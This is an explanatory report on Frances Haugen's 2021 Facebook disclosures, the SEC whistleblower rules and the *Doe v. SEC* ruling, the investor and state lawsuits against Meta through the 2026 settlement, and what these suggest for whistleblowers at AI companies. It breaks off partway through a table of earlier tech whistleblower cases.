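# Frances Haugen's disclosures about Facebook and their lessons for AI whistleblowers

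## What Haugen did in 2021 and the law she relied on

Frances Haugen is an American data engineer and product manager who worked at Facebook from 2019 to 2021. Before she left, she copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research and discussion. She gave them to Congress, *The Wall Street Journal* and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws against misleading investors. The *Journal* began publishing a series based on the documents, the Facebook Files, in September 2021. Facebook renamed itself Meta the following month.

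People who argue about how AI insiders should raise concerns cite Haugen's case because she gave the same information to a regulator, legislators and the press, and Facebook never sued her. Like Facebook, AI companies hold research that outsiders cannot see. In a public conversation with the Journal reporter Jeff Horwitz, Haugen argued that as opaque systems run more of the economy, only insiders will know which questions to ask (Hendrix, *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect One Year On*, 2022).

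### The order of events

Haugen and Horwitz both say that she approached the reporter before she approached a lawyer. Some retellings get this order wrong, and it matters to anyone who wants to copy her. AIWI's *Frances Haugen*, a case study by a group that supports AI whistleblowers, describes her as going to a lawyer first.

Around the 2020 election, Horwitz messaged Facebook employees on LinkedIn, and for a month nobody answered. Haugen worked on the civic integrity team, which dealt with election interference and related safety problems. Facebook dissolved the team in December 2020, and Horwitz told Stelter in *How a LinkedIn message paved the way for ‘The Facebook Files’* that he first heard from her that same day. They met early that month on a hiking trail in Oakland, according to a New York Times column that Deccan Herald reprinted.

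Months later, in spring 2021, Haugen contacted the lawyer John Tye, founder of the legal nonprofit Whistleblower Aid, through a mutual connection, as Mac and Kang reported in *Whistle-Blower Says Facebook ‘Chooses Profits Over Safety’* (2021).

Her departure was partly an accident. She had moved to Puerto Rico and then learned that Facebook did not let its staff work from a US territory, so she had to return or resign. Horwitz flew out, and she spent her last three weeks or so searching the company's systems while he asked questions. Some of what she opened concerned Instagram, which Facebook owned and on which she had never worked. She left in May. (A Journal article says that she resigned in April, which fits if she gave notice then.)

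The date of the SEC filings is the least certain part of the chronology. Shacknews' *Facebook (FB) whistleblower Frances Haugen has filed multiple complaints with the SEC*, from early October 2021, puts them "in the last month". Fortune (2021) reports that she supplied documents to the SEC "over several months". One complaint discusses Facebook's response to the House committee on the January 6 attack, which the House created only at the end of June 2021, so she cannot have filed that complaint before the summer. Haugen therefore went to the reporter first, then the lawyer, then the SEC. It is unclear whether the SEC received the first complaint before the Journal published its first article.

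That article appeared on 13 September. Haugen revealed her name on CBS's *60 Minutes* on 3 October and testified to a Senate subcommittee on 5 October. On a call on 7 October, a communications firm working with her offered redacted documents to a consortium that grew to include 17 other US outlets, with a parallel group in Europe. The Journal's team, which had not expected to share its source, left the call early. The first consortium stories came out on 22 October. Whistleblower Aid filed two more SEC complaints in February 2022, on climate and covid-19 misinformation, according to a Washington Post report excerpted by the Social Science Research Council.

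### How the SEC programme works

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. A whistleblower submits a written tip about a possible breach of the securities laws, either through the SEC's website or on Form TCR (tip, complaint or referral). To qualify for an award, the tip must contain "original information", which the SEC did not already have from another source. Whistleblowers can stay anonymous, but to be eligible for an award they must then file through a lawyer.

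SEC staff review the tip and decide whether to investigate. According to a guide to Haugen's filings in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, they have no deadline and may pass the material to the Justice Department, other agencies or state attorneys general. If the SEC brings a case and wins sanctions of more than $1 million, the whistleblower is entitled to 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. By 2020 whistleblower tips had led to $2.7 billion in sanctions, and the SEC had paid whistleblowers $500 million.

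The Act also protects whistleblowers from retaliation. An employee whose company fires or demotes them for going to the SEC can sue for reinstatement and double back pay. Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, was dismissed after he reported suspected securities violations to senior management but not to the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him, because the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC. An employee who tells only a manager, a senator or a journalist therefore has no retaliation claim under Dodd-Frank. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 does cover reports to a supervisor or a member of Congress, but its remedies are smaller and its deadlines shorter.

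An SEC rule forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with its staff about a possible violation, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. A non-disclosure agreement therefore cannot stop an employee from talking to the SEC about a possible violation, though it may still bind an employee who talks to a newspaper.

### Tye's advice and the doubts about it

Tye gave his account in The Markup's *The Making of a Modern Whistleblower* (2021). His first call with Haugen lasted about 20 minutes, and his first advice was to file with the SEC. Haugen hesitated because she did not want to be the company's adversary. Tye told her that filing would trigger the protections of Dodd-Frank and Sarbanes-Oxley, and that the SEC was one of the agencies most likely to take enforcement action over what she had found.

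The first reason was weaker than it sounds, because retaliation usually means losing a job or a promotion, and Haugen had already left Facebook. When Julia Angwin, The Markup's editor, raised this, Tye replied that courts had applied other statutes, such as the one on employment discrimination, to retaliation after employment, and he expected them to read Dodd-Frank and Sarbanes-Oxley the same way. That is a reasonable prediction, but he had no ruling on either statute to point to. His position on her contract was stronger, because the confidentiality agreement she had signed with Facebook explicitly said that it did not stop her from going to the SEC or Congress.

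Her dealings with the Journal were the legally riskiest part of her plan. In 2011, in *Tides v. Boeing*, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect two auditors who had talked to a newspaper. Gregory Keating, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green who defends employers against whistleblowers, told the Journal in October 2021 that disclosure to the press brings more legal risk. By then Facebook had promised the Senate that it would not retaliate against her for speaking to Congress, but it had made no such promise about regulators or the press.

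### Eight complaints, and one in detail

SEC complaints usually stay confidential. These became public because *60 Minutes* got them from a congressional source and posted them. In *Facebook whistleblower asserts company concealed the extent of harm it causes*, Sherry (2021) called this "a rare look" at the process. All eight complaints compare a public statement by the company with an internal document. The table draws on Just Security's guide and on CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*.

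| Subject | What Facebook had said publicly | What the complaint cited from inside |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers' health | Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg did not believe the platform harms children | Survey results on suicidal thoughts, eating issues and body image |
| 2020 election and January 6 | It removes content that incites violence | A test account that followed mainstream conservative pages got conspiracy recommendations within two days |
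| Ethnic violence abroad | It was taking "the right corrective actions" after Myanmar | Without Hindi and Bengali detection tools, much anti-Muslim content went unflagged |
| "XCheck" for prominent users | The same rules apply to everyone | Staff reviewed less than 10 percent of these users' flagged content |
| 2018 change to the news feed | It would favour friends and family | More negative comments on a post brought its link more traffic |
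| Human trafficking | Its policies forbid it | The platform "enables all three stages" of exploitation |
| Audience size | Figures given to investors and advertisers | People with several accounts inflated the reach of adverts |
| Hate speech | It proactively removes over 90 percent of what it identifies | It removes as little as 3 to 5 percent of all hate speech |

The last row shows why the method requires caution, since the two figures in that row could both be true. One is a share of the hate speech Facebook identified, and the other is a share of all the hate speech on the platform. An investor could still have been misled, but the complaint would have to show how.

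The five-page complaint about teenagers had to connect a harm to girls with a loss to shareholders, because the SEC has authority over material misstatements but not over adolescent mental health. A material misstatement is a false or misleading statement that a reasonable investor would consider important.

The complaint began with Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress in March 2021 and contrasted it with three internal findings. According to the complaint, 13.5 percent of teen girls on Instagram said the app made thoughts of suicide and self-injury worse, 17 percent said it made eating issues worse, and a company slide read "We make body image issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls." To turn the company's silence about a public harm into a claim that it had misled the market, the complaint gave three reasons why investors would care. Teenagers and parents who knew the truth might leave, which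 would cut advertising revenue. Some investors would refuse to own the stock on ethical grounds, and others would avoid it for fear of a regulatory crackdown.

The 13.5 percent is a share of the teenage girls who had already reported thoughts of suicide or self-injury, although the complaint's wording suggests a share of all girls on Instagram. The 17 percent and the one in three are likewise shares of girls who had reported eating issues and body image problems. Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1* describes the survey, which covered Instagram users aged 13 and over in six countries and whose results were presented internally in November 2019. Each person first answered six randomly chosen questions about whether they had had a particular problem, on Instagram or elsewhere, in the past 30 days. Only those who reported at least one problem got follow-up questions, which covered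 a single problem and included whether Instagram had made it better, made it worse or had no impact.

Also, fewer than 150 teenage girls answered the follow-up on body image, so "one in three" means fewer than 50 girls. The survey was not representative and could not show cause and effect. Large peer-reviewed studies of young people and media had found few correlations, and the researcher Candice Odgers described their results to Michigan Public (2021) as "mostly null".

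(A similar number in the Journal is a different finding. Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman (2021), in *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic For Teen Girls, Its Research Shows*, wrote that 13 percent of British teenagers with suicidal thoughts, and 6 percent of American ones, traced them to Instagram. That came from a separate survey, and Facebook later said that the two percentages rested on about 16 respondents.)

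These limits weaken the headline more than the legal claim. The complaint had to show that Facebook's chief executive reassured Congress while the company held contrary evidence, not that Instagram harms girls. Wells and colleagues reported that a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg had cited the research. But thin evidence also helps the defence, because Zuckerberg had testified to what he believed, and a person can know of a small survey, discount it and sincerely believe the opposite.

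Thomson Reuters published a broader doubt based on a contrast with Volkswagen, which had hidden a scheme to cheat emissions tests. Facebook had mostly said that it was doing its best, and Haugen herself doubted that its staff were malevolent. The legal theory was also less new than The Markup suggested by calling the strategy "novel". Orr (2019) had described a petition in which an earlier whistleblower argued to the SEC that Facebook was misleading shareholders about terrorist content.

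### What it cost, and why she gave up anonymity

Whistleblower Aid had spent hundreds of thousands of dollars before the public knew there was a Facebook whistleblower. By 9 October 2021 the total was "well over a quarter million dollars", Tye said. The money paid for lawyers, security, media coaching, travel, hardware and a team to redact the documents before they reached Congress. Tye said Haugen could not have paid for all this herself. She did live on her own savings, which she attributed to buying cryptocurrency at the right time.

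Haugen was unhappy with parts of the support she received. She told Horwitz in 2022 that Whistleblower Aid suited national security cases better than hers, that she had not known how to compare lawyers, and that the process came "very close" to disaster. She also said she felt "kind of guilty that people are modeling their whistleblows on mine."

Her first instinct was to stay anonymous, and she did not fully decide against it until August. Tye told her that she could not have a public voice on policy without giving her name. Her lawyers also thought that Facebook would expose her anyway. The company's systems recorded which documents she had opened, so it could identify her once the Journal asked for comment. By going on television, she chose how she was introduced to the public instead of leaving that to Facebook.

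### Facebook's reply

Facebook mainly responded that the Journal had mischaracterised its research. Raychoudhury (2021), the company's head of research, argued in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* that on 11 of 12 issues, more of the girls who struggled with the issue said Instagram made it better than worse. Among those with suicidal thoughts, 38 percent said Instagram made things better and 49 percent said it had no impact, which leaves 13 percent, the same figure as in the complaint. Raychoudhury also objected that the one-in-three figure referred only to girls with body image issues and that the Journal had not made this explicit. This is fair as a criticism of the complaint, but less so of the Journal, whose article did say that the slide summarised research "about teen girls who experience the issues".

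On 29 September Facebook published two of the research decks with its own notes, some of which criticised its researchers' headlines. The company disputed what the documents meant, but releasing them confirmed that they were real.

After the Senate hearing, Facebook's spokespeople questioned how much Haugen knew, saying that she had worked there for less than two years, had not attended high-level decision-making meetings and had testified about subjects she did not work on. It was true that she had not worked on Instagram. That is a good reason for caution about her account of executives' motives, but a weaker answer to complaints that quoted the company's own files. A spokesperson also described the documents as "stolen", and Whistleblower Aid raised money for her defence in case she was sued. Facebook never sued her, so no court has ruled on whether the law would have protected her.

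## The case for following Haugen's route, and what it achieved at Facebook

*The Social Reckoning*, Aaron Sorkin's film about Haugen, opened in cinemas in October 2026 with Mikey Madison playing her. Haugen used the publicity to address people who work on AI. She told Nolan (2026), in *The Facebook whistleblower behind 'The Social Reckoning'*, that she hopes staff at the frontier AI labs will see themselves in her character and speak up if they see something wrong. The same week, the public radio broadcaster KUAR attributed a stronger claim to her in the headline *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen says helping whistleblowers is the best hope* (2026), meaning the best hope of reining in AI, though the wording is KUAR's and may not be hers.

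She also treats speaking up as a duty. "It's not free to keep a secret," she told Cadwalladr (2026) in *‘We have a $1tn company acting desperate’*. She ranked being an employee third, after being a human being and a citizen. In the same interview, she said the film was "inspired by" her life, not "based on" it, because it condenses the timeline. Someone at an AI company who used the film as a guide would therefore misjudge how long she prepared.

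Her underlying argument is that outsiders can't check Meta's product the way they check physical ones. In *Facebook whistleblower*, she told Connor that society tests cars for safety and that any environmentalist can scrape the paint off a mug and test it for lead. Meta was the first company to make an intangible, personalised product at such a scale, and nobody had developed similar habits for checking one. If every user sees a different feed, a researcher with one account learns little about the other feeds, and the people who can see them all work for the company.

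Haugen does not want AI development to pause. "We have never done a prohibition where we could properly check," she told Nolan, and she expects that whoever refused to slow down would win the race. She prefers one part of a plan by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, under which AI labs would give outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like access" to check safety practices and report incidents. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Haugen wants the law to require such audits across the industry, much as outside auditors are entitled to review a bank's books. These audits would also weaken her objection to a pause, because they would make one easier to verify. She grants that AI companies publish far more research than Facebook ever did, but she questions whether it reflects what happens inside them.

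The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) includes Haugen among its case studies for people in the industry. It treats hers as partly an AI case because she alleged that Facebook was mismanaging the AI systems that decide what users see. AIWI says that her evidence contributed to new European laws and that Facebook took no legal action against her. But it also says it is unclear how far Facebook's changes in the following weeks addressed her central allegations. On the same page, AIWI offers readers a confidential conversation and help finding free legal counsel.

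The argument for combining regulators, the press and legislators is that each channel offers something the others lack. Reporting to the regulator gives legal cover, which is why Tye first advised Haugen to file with the SEC. The press creates pressure faster than any agency can. Legislators can question executives in public and create a record that others can cite. Material can also pass between channels, as when a congressional source gave Haugen's SEC complaints to *60 Minutes*. If one channel stalls, the others can continue.

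### The SEC

No SEC enforcement action on any of Haugen's ten complaints is publicly known.

The SEC's silence does not prove that it did nothing. It may have investigated and closed the file without announcing it, or passed the material on to prosecutors or the states, as Just Security noted it can. Even a senator had to ask Meta about SEC investigations. In an April 2025 letter about the company's employment agreements, Republican senator Chuck Grassley requested the number, basis and outcome of all SEC investigations of Meta since 2015 (Grassley 2025).

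Sceptics have a simpler explanation, that harm to users is not securities fraud. A company that injures its customers may break product safety or consumer law, but it defrauds its investors only if it makes a material misstatement. Many of Facebook's statements about safety expressed a belief or described an effort, which makes them hard to prove false. Sceptics can add that if silence about any harm counts as deceit, every corporate scandal becomes a securities case, and that shareholders, the supposed victims, bear the fine.

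The SEC has stretched the law somewhat in this direction before. In 2019, Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's misuse of user data. Haugen's defenders can also argue that the subject of a lie doesn't matter if investors would have cared about the truth. The SEC has never publicly ruled on her version of the theory, but a federal judge has considered a closely related one in a case brought by investors.

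### The investors' lawsuit

In November 2021 the law firm BLB&G sued Meta and several executives on behalf of people who had bought its shares between 27 April and 21 October that year. The lead plaintiffs are an Ohio public pension fund and another pension investor, PFA Pension. Haugen contributed more to this case than to any of the other legal consequences. MediaPost's *Meta Can't Shake Securities Fraud Suit Over Statements About Content, Teen Safety* described the complaint as drawing largely on information she had provided. BLB&G's own history of the case, *In re Meta Platforms, Inc. Securities Litigation*, lists the events that revealed the truth: the Facebook Files, her *60 Minutes* interview and CBS's publication of the eight SEC complaints. Publishing the SEC complaints therefore helped investors, regardless of what the SEC did with them.

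Meta asked the court to dismiss *Ohio Public Employees Retirement System v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024). In September 2024 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín granted the request in part and denied it in part. At this stage a judge assumes the facts the plaintiffs allege are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation.

The claims about teenagers were the most successful. The fund challenged 17 statements about Instagram and young users, according to Courthouse News' *Meta must face claims that it misled the public*. In one, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, called research on the app's effects "bi-directional", meaning it found small harms and small benefits. Meta argued that its internal research did not make such statements false. The judge disagreed, because the investors had cited extensive internal research showing harm. She also let the fund challenge statements about safety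 measures, because it alleged that Meta had already concluded that the measures did not improve well-being but "could make them look good".

The claims about misinformation and divisive content failed. The investors based them on Journal articles that quoted internal reports from 2017 to 2019, but the judge wanted details that the quotations lacked, such as who wrote the reports and what they contained. She added that the reports would not have been enough even with those details, because a report that Meta's algorithm had bad side effects did not contradict the company's statement that it was working to reduce harmful content.

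The sceptics were only partly right about Haugen's theory. A company does not commit fraud merely by knowing about a harm while promising to work on it, but it may if it describes the evidence as balanced while holding research that points the other way. Keeping the author, date and full text of each document would help an insider support this kind of case, because a newspaper's excerpt may not satisfy a court.

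In the last reported step, in December 2025, the investors asked the court to certify the class, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone who bought shares in the period. MLex's *Shareholders push to certify class in Meta securities case* (2025) summarised the motion, which covers the safety of young users and the XCheck programme for prominent accounts. The investors say the disclosures cut Meta's stock value by more than 14 percent. They still have to prove that the disclosures caused that fall and that the executives knew, or recklessly ignored, that their statements were misleading.

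### Legislators and other regulators

Haugen's testimony gave Congress a public record, but two bills she supported had not become law when AIWI wrote its case study, shortly before the trials of 2026. The Kids Online Safety Act would require platforms to protect minors from certain harms, and the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would give independent researchers access to platform data. AIWI also lists an attempt by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to reopen a 2020 case against the company and ban it from making money from children's data.

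Europe did legislate, and AIWI says that Haugen's evidence contributed to the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act, which require large platforms to assess and reduce risks. But the European Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, while Haugen still worked at Facebook. She visited the parliaments in London and Brussels in late 2021, when lawmakers were finishing their texts, so she may have strengthened these laws but did not start them.

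The quickest result came from Facebook itself, which paused work on a version of Instagram for younger children within weeks of the first Journal article.

### Two verdicts and a settlement

The largest consequences came from state governments and juries, which were not part of her plan. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and put minors at risk. Pascual (2026) reported in El País that Meta and YouTube lost a case in Los Angeles over fostering addiction.

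The New Mexico verdict is close to what Haugen had alleged to the SEC, except that it concerned misled consumers rather than misled investors. Consumer law suits her evidence better than securities law does, because a state does not have to show that the misleading statements would have mattered to investors. The Los Angeles case was more about how the companies had designed their products, so it depended less on the contrast her complaints drew between public statements and internal research.

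Twenty-nine states sued Meta in federal court in 2023. In June 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to decide their claims before trial, because the two sides disputed the facts on deception, harmful design and Meta's knowledge of users under 13. A trial of four states' claims opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August. Eight days later Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and the judge approved the deal within hours, as Michigan Public reported.

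The settlement's headline sum is about $17 billion, but only $12 billion is guaranteed. The remaining $5 billion or so depends on whether rivals such as TikTok and YouTube accept similar restrictions and payments, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). The judge doubted that they would, the Daily Journal reported, since they are not parties to the case. Meta will pay over ten years, so the guaranteed part averages $1.2 billion a year. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports 2025 revenue of $201 billion, which makes the average annual payment about 0.6 percent of that year's revenue.

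The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes that Meta must make for users under 18:

- a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift and which falls to one hour if rivals agree to similar terms
- a default block from midnight to 6 a.m., which would widen to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. on the same condition
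- no notifications at night or during school hours, no visible counts of likes, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- the option of a feed that no algorithm has personalised
- a reply within six hours to 90 percent of teenagers' reports of harmful content

Meta must also estimate users' ages, accept an independent auditor, and avoid making false or misleading statements about its safety features. The last requirement is the settlement term closest to what Haugen asked of the SEC.

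Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Individuals and school districts can continue their own suits, as JURIST reported in *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Critics have objected to the terms for opposite reasons. Techdirt argued in *Meta’s $17 Billion Settlement Is A Bad Deal For Teens* (2026) that the deal harms all users, especially teenagers, by building age checks into the platforms. Jennifer King of Stanford University told Bansal and Hendrix that it does not restrict infinite scroll, and Meetali Jain of the advocacy group Tech Justice Law said that it relies too heavily on parents.

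The audit may be the weakest point for Haugen's purposes. The auditor can examine Meta's raw data, internal documents and staff communications, which is more than any outsider could see in 2021. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, pointed out that the states apparently have to keep the reports confidential. If so, parents and researchers will still depend on what Meta chooses to publish or on another leak.

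### How much of this was Haugen's doing

Haugen's disclosures helped start the states' case. Ortutay and Chan write that the lawsuit came out of an investigation by a bipartisan group of attorneys general, which followed newspaper reports, "first by The Wall Street Journal in 2021". Pascual credits her evidence with helping many parents connect their children's problems to social media, after which thousands of families sued.

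Much of the evidence the states put before the jury five years later came from sources other than Haugen. Their lawyers questioned Mosseri about "Take a Break", a feature that prompts users to close the app, and accused him of praising it in public when few teenagers used it. Instagram launched that feature in December 2021, seven months after Haugen left, so figures on its use cannot have come from her. None of her eight SEC complaints was about the claim that Meta collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Once a lawsuit is under way, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents through discovery, the court-supervised exchange of evidence, so they no longer need an employee's photographs of them.

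They also had other insiders, including Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had worked on child safety at the company. He testified in August 2026 that Meta consistently put profit before safety and built its products around how often and how long people used them. Béjar could describe this from his own experience, and the defence can cross-examine him. A jury can weigh such testimony in a way that it cannot weigh a slide from an anonymous research team.

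Haugen therefore played an important part in the $17 billion settlement, but she doesn't deserve all the credit for it. The states might eventually have investigated Instagram without her, but they would have started later, though it's unclear how much later, and known less about which documents to ask for. She had told Horwitz that insiders have the advantage of knowing what to ask for.

The evidence is also stronger for the press than for the other two channels she chose, the SEC and Congress. Both the investors' suit and the states' investigation followed publication in the press, and no public evidence connects either to action by the SEC. Congress provided a platform and a leaked set of complaints but passed no statute. A supporter of using all three channels can fairly reply that she might never have dared to publish without the legal cover of an SEC filing, which is a good reason to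 file even if the SEC is not expected to act.

All of this took years. The Journal published its first article in September 2021, the states sued in 2023, and Meta settled in August 2026, almost five years after the article. The investors waited nearly three years to learn which of their claims could proceed. Teenagers who were 13 when the Facebook Files appeared were adults by the time Meta agreed to limit teenagers' hours.

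Haugen's assessment has varied. In June 2026, after the two jury verdicts, El País used her words "We are worse off today than when I leaked the Facebook documents" as the headline of an interview. The day after the settlement, she called it a great starting point for regulating social media in the US, according to Hughes (2026). In October she told Nolan that she had seen no change of culture at Meta. Cadwalladr was harsher that same week, writing that "less than nothing" had happened to hold the company to account. That is no longer true of money or court orders. It is more accurate about holding individuals accountable, since the settlement included no admission of wrongdoing and Zuckerberg still runs the company.

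## The case for telling a regulator first, and what other tech cases show

Newspaper articles started most of what has happened to Meta, but one can still argue that Haugen talked to a reporter too early. The case for telling a regulator first is that a whistleblower can file with a government agency and go to the press the next day, but going to the press first may lose them legal advantages that no later filing restores. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto is a law firm known for defending whistleblowers who went to the media first, yet its *Whistleblowing to the Media* warns that a media disclosure can disqualify someone who acted in good faith, and it names retaliation as the biggest risk.

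One argument for telling a regulator first is that the law protects a report to the SEC much more strongly than a leak to a newspaper. Arnold & Porter's *Whistleblowing and the Media* (2025) describes a recent case in which the company UL sued a whistleblower for breaching the confidentiality terms of his employment agreements. He asked the court to dismiss the suit as contrary to public policy. In August 2025 a federal judge in Illinois ruled that giving confidential company information to the media was not protected reporting under federal or state law. Facebook never sued Haugen, so her experience shows little about what happens when a company does sue.

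The SEC can also demand documents and take testimony under oath, while a reporter depends on what sources bring. The agency normally keeps tips confidential, which matters if the evidence would be dangerous in public, such as a description of an unfixed security hole. But if the agency does nothing, that confidentiality means no one outside learns of the problem.

The remaining advantage is money, and here the order can decide everything.

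### How John Doe lost an award

The leading case is *John Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission*. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided it in April 2026 and reissued its opinion on 1 May. Judge Judith Rogers (2026) set out the facts without naming the whistleblower or the company.

Doe gave journalists information about misconduct at a large company. SEC staff read the resulting news reports and opened an investigation. A few days after the disclosure, a congressional committee wrote to Doe asking for an interview and documents, and he cooperated several times. The SEC first contacted him in the following months, asking to join an interview he had already scheduled with other agencies. He met its staff, who described his cooperation as voluntary. More than eleven months after that first contact, he filed a tip on Form TCR.

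The SEC won its case against the company and collected enough for whistleblower awards to be payable. Doe received nothing, although the SEC did not dispute that Doe's information was original and had led to the case. Two other whistleblowers received $12 million from the same investigation, according to Courthouse News' *DC Circuit probes whistleblower bid for SEC award* (2025).

The obstacle was that Dodd-Frank gives awards only to people who "voluntarily" provide information to the SEC. Under an SEC rule, a submission is voluntary if the whistleblower makes it before an authority asks them about the same subject. The authorities include the SEC, the industry's self-regulatory bodies and, when they are conducting an investigation, Congress, other federal agencies and state attorneys general. Someone who has volunteered the information to one of these other authorities before the SEC asks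 for it also qualifies, but someone who has given it only to a newspaper does not.

Under this rule, Doe had only the few days between his disclosure and the committee's letter in which to file. Agreeing to every later request could not help him, because the rule treats information given after a request as involuntary, even if the person was not compelled to give it.

Doe argued that Congress had meant to include people like him. Under Dodd-Frank, information in a news report can still count as "original" if the whistleblower was a source for the report. Rogers replied that originality, which concerns where the information came from, is a separate requirement from voluntariness, which concerns how it reached the SEC. Doe also argued that Congress had modelled Dodd-Frank on the tax whistleblower programme, which can pay people who went to the press first. But the tax law has no voluntariness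 requirement, so Rogers inferred that Congress had added one to Dodd-Frank deliberately.

His simplest and perhaps best argument was that "voluntarily" ordinarily means of one's own free will. The court refused to consider it because he had not raised it with the SEC. The court therefore upheld the SEC's rule without deciding whether the rule gives the word its best meaning.

Doe's free speech argument also failed. Rogers wrote that the SEC had refused him because he had not told it in time, and that "Nothing in the statute or rules prevented him from doing both". On this reading, a source may talk to a journalist first and still qualify if they file before any listed authority contacts them. Haugen, who met Horwitz months before she filed, could have passed the same test.

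Doe did win on one point. The SEC can exempt a whistleblower from its requirements when that serves the public interest, and he had cited awards from 2014 and 2019 in which it waived the requirement that information be given voluntarily. The SEC had dismissed his request in a footnote that restated the programme's general purpose. Rogers found this inadequate because the SEC had addressed neither Doe's extensive cooperation nor its own earlier waivers. The court cancelled the refusal and told the SEC to reconsider. Doe may still be paid, but he has no right to an award, and the SEC can refuse again if it justifies its decision.

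On 23 June 2026, Rogers and the other judges declined to rehear the case, and none of them asked for a vote. Doe (2026), in *Application Directed to the Honorable John G. Roberts, Jr. for an Extension*, then asked for more time to take it to the Supreme Court. The Chief Justice extended the deadline to 20 November, according to the docket for the U.S. Supreme Court's *John Doe, Applicant v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), but the extension doesn't mean the Court will hear the case. The planned appeal is narrower than the dispute over the press. In 2024, while Doe's case was pending, the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that judges must interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies. Doe says he could not have forfeited an argument based on a ruling that did not yet exist. If he won on that point, a court would still have to decide what "voluntarily" means.

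### The dispute over media-first whistleblowers

A whistleblower who files before anyone calls may still be too late for an award if the article is already out, because Dodd-Frank also requires that the information "led to" the successful enforcement action. The National Whistleblower Center's *The Importance of NWC's Amicus Brief in Doe v. SEC* (2026) describes two people who published reports online. The SEC found the reports, opened an investigation and won. It conceded that the two were the original sources and that they filed their forms on time, with the reports attached. But in September 2025 it refused them awards because its staff had opened the investigation after reading the reports online, not the forms.

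The two whistleblowers appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit, where their cases were pending in March 2026. If the SEC wins, sources will be able to rely much less on Rogers's assurance about the press. A source could file before any official contacted them and still lose the award because an SEC lawyer had read the news that morning.

In September 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the SEC's denial of an award to another whistleblower who had gone to the media first. He had told a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme, and Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award* reports that he gave the SEC the same information only when its investigation was well under way. *D.C. Circuit Sets Harmful Precedent for Media-First Whistleblowers* (Jones, 2026) reports that the judges split two to one and that the majority found his later submission had not contributed to the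 case. Jones adds that an SEC official had urged the journalist to tell the whistleblower to file.

Jones has a personal stake in this question. She managed Florida's covid-19 data systems, and in July 2026 a state appeals court ruled against her because she had not filed a formal complaint before she was fired. She presents the bribery ruling as a punishment for telling the wrong people first, while Law360's account puts more weight on the delay. On either account, the whistleblower in the bribery case would have been safer filing before he spoke to the journalist.

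The objection is that the SEC refuses to pay the people whose disclosures start its investigations. The National Whistleblower Center (2026) argues in a brief to the Eleventh Circuit that Congress had already rejected this result. An older law had barred private fraud suits when the government already had the information, even if the person suing had supplied it. Congress repealed that bar in 1986 and protected "original sources", and the Center says Congress borrowed the idea for Dodd-Frank. Stephen Kohn, the Center's chairman, calls it a paradox that whistleblowers now do better financially by keeping evidence out of public view. Kohn wrote the brief and also represented Doe, so the Center is not independent of Doe's lawyers.

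The brief's three examples vary in strength. Aaron Westrick gave the media information about defective bulletproof vests before he sued under the False Claims Act, which is the pattern the Center wants to protect, and the government eventually recovered more than $100 million in related cases. Sherron Watkins of Enron fits that pattern less well, since she took her warning to the company's chairman, and other people's reporting prompted the investigation. The third example is Erika Cheung of the blood-testing company Theranos. The brief says regulators acted only after *The Wall Street Journal* published the allegations, but federal inspectors were already visiting Theranos in September 2015, a month before the first article. The *Journal*'s coverage may well have made regulators act more forcefully, but that is a weaker claim than the brief's.

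News organisations including *The Guardian* and the Associated Press supported Doe in the D.C. Circuit. They argued that a source must choose between informing the public quickly at personal expense and going to the SEC, which can keep the information "under wraps" for as long as it likes. At the hearing, Courthouse News reported, Judge Cornelia Pillard responded with a hypothetical in which a source tells a small regional newspaper and the SEC sees the article six months later. An award for going straight to the SEC prevents that delay. This is a good reason for the rule in general, but it doesn't fit Doe's case well, because SEC staff had read the news and acted. Pillard acknowledged "an unfairness".

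The critics have the stronger argument about fairness, and perhaps about what the law should be. But this gives an individual no reason to delay filing, because filing before publication satisfies both requirements as the SEC reads them and leaves the source free to talk. The Center asked the SEC in 2022 to write rules for media-first whistleblowers, and four years later its petition was still pending. The Center also warns that US laws on commodities trading, money laundering and vehicle safety define "original information" in the same way, so the dispute extends beyond the SEC.

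### Four earlier cases

The best-known tech whistleblowers did not all start with the press, and those who started elsewhere did not necessarily get more from the authorities.

| Whistleblower | Order of disclosure | Public result | Personal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christopher Wylie, Cambridge Analytica | A journalist from 2017; British authorities before publication in March 2018 | Facebook paid the SEC $100 million in 2019 | Facebook suspended his accounts |
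| Sophie Zhang, Facebook | Managers; a leaked internal memo in September 2020; *The Guardian* in April 2021 | Facebook removed some fake accounts; no known penalty | Lost her job and turned down severance pay |
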